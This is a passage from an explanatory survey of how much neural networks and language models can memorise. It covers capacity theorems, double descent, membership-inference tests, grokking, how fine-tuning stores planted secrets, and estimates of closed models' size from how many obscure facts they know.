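Some theorems also seem to contradict the idea that capacity is proportional to parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no transformer can do it with substantially fewer. This number hardly depends on the length of the sequences. If the transformer has to label every token in N sequences of n tokens, it needs about √(nN) parameters.

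These networks need so few parameters because each parameter holds a very long number. A million coin-toss labels contain a million bits, so a network that stores them in 1,000 parameters must hold an average of 1,000 bits in each. Constructions of this kind divide the N items into about √N groups and write each group's labels one after another as the digits of a single number. The network first identifies which group an input belongs to, and further layers extract the digit for that input's label.

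With ordinary 32-bit parameters, a million coin-toss labels need at least 31,250 parameters, and this minimum doubles when the number of labels doubles. The square-root theorem is correct, but it can't apply to large datasets when the precision is fixed. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, the construction also needs about √N layers, or around 1,000 for a million sequences.

Kajitsuka and Sato also assume that any two different token vectors are at least a minimum distance apart. Without such a condition, the smooth networks covered by Sontag's theorem need about N/2 parameters to memorise any N points, even if each parameter can have unlimited precision.

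The logarithmic law for width does not contradict the theorem, even though the square of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than a square root. The fitted law would fall below √N only at roughly 700 million facts, far beyond the measured range, where the largest network had 4,617 parameters outside the table and the square root of 49,920 is about 223. Even a count below √N would be consistent with the theorem, which treats token vectors as given. In the experiment, training also adjusts the table, whose parameters store most of the information.

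### An exact limit for a linear memory

Theorists have calculated the limit exactly for a much simpler network, the linear associative memory. It is a single d × d matrix of weights that links p inputs to p outputs. Each input and output has its own vector of d random numbers, which stays fixed during training. To recall an association, the network multiplies the input vector by the matrix and scores every output by how well its vector matches the result. The association counts as stored if the correct output scores highest.

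Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, find that for large d, all p associations can be stored only up to

$$\frac{p\ln p}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A rough argument with Gardner's formula gives the same result. The correct output must score higher than p − 1 other outputs, whose scores are roughly random. The highest of these is typically √(2 ln p) standard deviations above the average, so the correct score needs a margin κ of about that size. For large margins, Gardner's formula allows about 1/κ² associations per weight, so p/d² is about 1/(2 ln p).

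A matrix of width 1,000 has a million weights and can store about 46,500 associations. Each association picks out one of 46,500 outputs, so it carries 15.5 bits. The total is about 720,000 bits, or 0.72 bits per weight, and this ratio is the same for any large width. Doubling the width to 2,000 quadruples the number of weights but raises the number of associations only 3.6-fold, to about 166,000, because each one now carries more bits.

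Giorlandino and colleagues proved this limit for an easier version of the problem, in which every input has its own separate set of competing outputs. Barnfield and colleagues have since proved it for the original problem. In experiments, networks of moderate width stored somewhat more than the limit, because it is exact only for very large networks and capacity approaches it slowly as networks grow.

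The token vectors in this linear memory can't store anything. It would need a width of about 1,040 to hold 49,920 associations, compared with 19 for the transformer that could train its embedding table. The comparison is not exact, because the transformer chose among 16,640 possible answers and also had an attention layer and an MLP. But most of the difference in width arises because the linear memory has to fit all the information into d² weights, while the transformer gains another row of trainable parameters with every new entity.

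## What measured capacity predicts about models trained on real data

A model's capacity for random items might predict things such as how much text it can take in before it has to generalise, or how easily an outsider can find out which texts it trained on. Researchers have tested several such predictions, with mixed results. This capacity doesn't show how much of its ordinary training text the model has stored.

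### Separating stored text from general knowledge

For real text, where uniform guessing can't serve as the baseline, Morris and colleagues use a reference model, a second language model that represents general knowledge of the language. If ℓ(x) is the codelength of a text x, the number of bits stored about it is

$$m(x)=\max\bigl(0,\ \ell_{\text{reference}}(x)-\ell_{\text{trained}}(x)\bigr)$$

The measured amount of memorisation depends on how good the reference model is. Suppose the trained model encodes a text in 150 bits. If a weak reference needs 220 bits, the measured amount would be 70 bits, including some general knowledge that the reference lacks. With a stronger reference that needs 180 bits, it would be 30. If the reference needs only 140 bits, the measured amount would be zero, even if the trained model had stored part of the text.

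The choice of reference model affects how the number of stored bits appears to change with the size of the dataset. Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full range of text as one of their references. Measured against it, the total rose at first, because a small model can learn to predict a small training set better than the large model does. The total fell on bigger training sets, where the small model had begun to generalise but predicted the average text less well than the large model did, so most texts counted as zero bits. Part of the fall therefore comes from the choice of reference and doesn't show that the small model's weights held less information.

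### A peak in test loss when the model is full

In double descent, test loss (the loss on data that a model did not train on) falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model or the training set grows. Nakkiran and colleagues introduced effective model complexity to predict where the peak occurs. They expected the peak where a network can only just fit its training set.

Morris and colleagues tested the same idea, measuring both dataset size and model capacity in bits. When they trained models on random sequences, the peak came just as the size of the dataset passed the model's measured capacity. They saw a similar peak with real text, where test loss began to improve only once the dataset exceeded roughly 100,000 texts, depending on the size of the model. Their explanation is that a full model can no longer store each text separately, so it has to use what the texts have in common.

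That can't explain the peak for random sequences, which have nothing in common. A more likely cause is overconfidence. A model that has memorised its whole training set also makes confident predictions about unseen sequences, and nearly all of them are wrong. Once the dataset is too large to memorise, the predictions become less confident and the loss falls back towards that of uniform guessing. So the peak shows where complete memorisation ends, whether or not the data contains anything to generalise.

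The test is also less exact for real text, because nobody knows how many bits a text contains. If a 64-token text takes 250 bits, about 100,000 texts would fill a model with seven million parameters, but if it takes 150 bits, the model could hold 168,000.

### Telling whether a text was in the training set

A loss-based membership test uses a model's loss on a text to predict whether the text was in the model's training data. Morris and colleagues expected the test to work well when a model has plenty of capacity for each text and to fail when it has little.

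They fitted an S-shaped curve to results from small models, then used it to choose training sets for two larger ones with the GPT-2 design. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that really were in the training set with the share of training texts that the test flags. Guessing scores 0.5. The third column assumes 3.6 bits per parameter:

| Parameters | Training texts | Capacity per text | Predicted score | Observed score |
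|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Five of the six predictions were within four percentage points of the measured score. The sixth, 0.75 for the smaller model, was about nine points too high. Morris and colleagues point out that the curve is steepest there, so a small error in its position causes a large error in the score. Both predictions of 0.75 were too high, though, so the middle of the curve may be slightly wrong for larger models.

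The formula for the curve also seems to contain a misprint. The 2025 version of the paper prints the ratio of capacity to dataset size upside down, so the formula gives near-perfect scores for very large training sets and chance-level scores for tiny ones. Inverting the ratio corrects this.

The good predictions support the capacity measurement less than they appear to. Capacity enters the calculation only as a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, so the predicted scores would have been the same with a capacity of 2 bits per parameter instead of 3.6, or with a curve based on parameters per text. The test does support the idea that the ratio of model size to data matters.

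Large language models typically train on 100 or more tokens per parameter. At 100, a model has about 2.3 bits of capacity for each 64-token text, far below the lowest row in the table. Morris and colleagues conclude that a loss-based test should do no better than guessing whether an average text was in such a model's training data. Texts that are unusual or occur many times in the training data could still be easy to detect, and a stronger test might also detect average ones.

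### Does capacity decide when a network generalises?

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on unseen examples. Morris and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that grokking begins when a model's capacity fills up. In the abstract of the 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, they say only that models begin to generalise at that point.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* examines the link directly, using small transformers that learn division modulo a prime number p. Here a/b is the whole number from 0 to p − 1 that, when multiplied by b, leaves a remainder of a on division by p. With p = 7, 3/2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7. The networks trained on half of all possible divisions and had to work out the other half.

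With p = 113, there are 6,328 training examples. Memorising their answers without using the rule would take about 43,300 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter measured for these networks, storing that much requires about 55,000 parameters. If capacity alone determined what networks learn first, those above this size would memorise the answers before learning the rule.

Instead, many networks well above the threshold generalised with no delay. They had enough capacity to memorise the answers but learned the rule sooner. The study therefore compared how long networks of each size took to generalise on division with how long they took to memorise random labels with the same number of bits. Both times fell as the networks grew, but memorisation time fell more. For p = 113, the fitted curves for the two times cross at about 243,000 parameters, more than four times the size at which capacity matches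 the data.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two times crossed was closely correlated with the size at which grokking began in all ten repeated runs (rank correlation 0.99). The crossing point also predicted where grokking began better than capacity alone did. But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing point, and this gap varied with the task and training settings. Tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

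The curves also implied that for primes above p ≈ 168, no network of any size would grok in every run. This prediction was roughly right. The researchers found five exceptions, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 197 or 199.

Capacity still matters in this account, because the time a network takes to memorise its data depends on how much of its capacity the data would fill. But the effect is gradual, with no threshold. A network too small to memorise its data can fit it only by finding a rule, while one with three times the capacity needed to memorise it may still find the rule first. The balance between memorising and finding a rule probably differs for natural text, where there is no single rule to find and nobody has measured how long each process takes.

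### How much capacity fine-tuning uses

Tan and colleagues measured how much a LoRA adapter stores when it learns a useful task instead of random data. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. SFT shows the model the correct answer and makes every token of it more probable. GRPO has the model generate several answers to each question and makes the rewarded ones more probable.

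The adapter added 2.2 million parameters to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. In the first task, the adapter was trained three times on each of 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers. For GRPO, the model generated eight answers each time it saw a problem and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods.

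To find out how much the adapter had stored about particular additions, Tan and colleagues first measured how many bits it saved when encoding the 2,000 training answers, compared with the original model. They then subtracted the bits it saved on 2,000 unseen answers, since those savings must come from learning addition. The two sets might differ in difficulty, so they made the same measurement on control adapters trained on other additions and subtracted that too:

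| Training method | Extra bits saved on training answers | Same measure for controls | Specific to the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 215 | 22 | about 193 |
| GRPO | 113 | 55 | about 57 |

SFT therefore stored about three times as much about its training examples at the same accuracy. The exact ratio is uncertain because the SFT controls varied by 36 bits (one standard deviation) across only three runs. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of the roughly 4.4 million bits the adapter could hold at 2 bits per parameter. SFT used less than 0.01% of that capacity for details of individual examples.

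The second task was to read a detail from a personnel record included in the question. Tan and colleagues added questions about secret codes to the training examples. The codes appeared only in the correct answers, so the model could answer these questions only from memory.

| Secret | Times planted | Bits in the secret | Stored by SFT | Stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit code | 4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
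| Eight-digit number | 1 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 4 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Eight-digit number | 16 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 0 |

During SFT, the model stored nearly all the bits of two-digit codes planted 16 or 64 times. Overall, it stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit numbers. The eight-digit numbers contain only about 950 bits in total, so the model missed the other 40% because it saw the numbers too few times, not because it lacked capacity.

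GRPO stored none of the secrets because it can only reinforce answers that the model generates. The model never generated a correct eight-digit number. Even for a two-digit code planted 64 times, at most ten of its 1,536 answers were correct. Training lowered the average codelength of such codes slightly, from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, but this counts as zero stored bits because it is still above the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess.

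In the addition task, by contrast, the model already produced most of the correct answers, so GRPO could reinforce them and store something about them. Tan and colleagues tested only one model and one all-or-nothing reward. A reward for partly correct answers might let GRPO store secrets digit by digit. Capacity shows how much private data an adapter could contain, but the training method and the number of repetitions strongly affect how much it does contain.

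### Estimating the size of closed models from what they know

Companies often don't disclose how many parameters their models have. If facts take up a fixed amount of space, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this with 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. (This is a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author.)

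The questions fall into seven levels of difficulty, set mainly by six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to level 3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and averaged each model's accuracy over the seven levels. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li uses this trend to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy.

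The measured capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter motivates the method but is not used in the calculation. Li estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits of information, so 1,400 such answers would total only about 12,600 bits, which a network with under 10,000 parameters could memorise. The method works only if the questions are a fair sample of everything a model might know. The straight line also results partly from the method itself, because Li used models of widely spaced sizes to sort the questions into levels.

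To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. For a closed model, the 90% range extends a factor of about 3.2 either side of the estimate. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the models Li used for calibration have more than about a trillion parameters, so the true uncertainty above that size is greater.

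These figures come from a revised version. The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found two serious problems with that version. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. Correcting both problems reduced the estimates for the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They don't consider the lower figure reliable either.

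In reply, Li published estimates for GPT-5.5 under several scoring rules. R² is the share of the variation in the open models' accuracy that their size explains:

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative level scores raised to zero | R² | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion |
| −0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion |
| −0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion |
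| −1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion |
| −1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion |

A good fit to open models therefore doesn't establish the size of a closed one. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version gives ranges and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. Even without that penalty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 7.6 trillion parameters in the reply to 4.7 trillion in the revision.

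Refusals also cause a large error in estimates of model size. Because the scale is logarithmic, a drop of five percentage points in accuracy halves the estimated size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make it about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, whereas the earlier model declined only 15%. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

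Two broader findings held up better. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41), which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on fictional biographies. Newer open models were also no more accurate on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed for the same knowledge had halved every 3.5 months, as in a law proposed for general benchmarks, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Sturgeon and Chan tested the first version of this result in several ways, and it held each time.

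A fixed capacity would predict a steady amount of knowledge per parameter, but observing this doesn't show that these models are full. They may miss obscure facts because few training documents mention them. For 78 of Li's questions, views of the relevant Wikipedia page correlated strongly (0.77) with the share of models that knew the answer. The models in the biography experiments were still far from full after 100 exposures to each fact, and many obscure facts probably appear far less often than that in training data.
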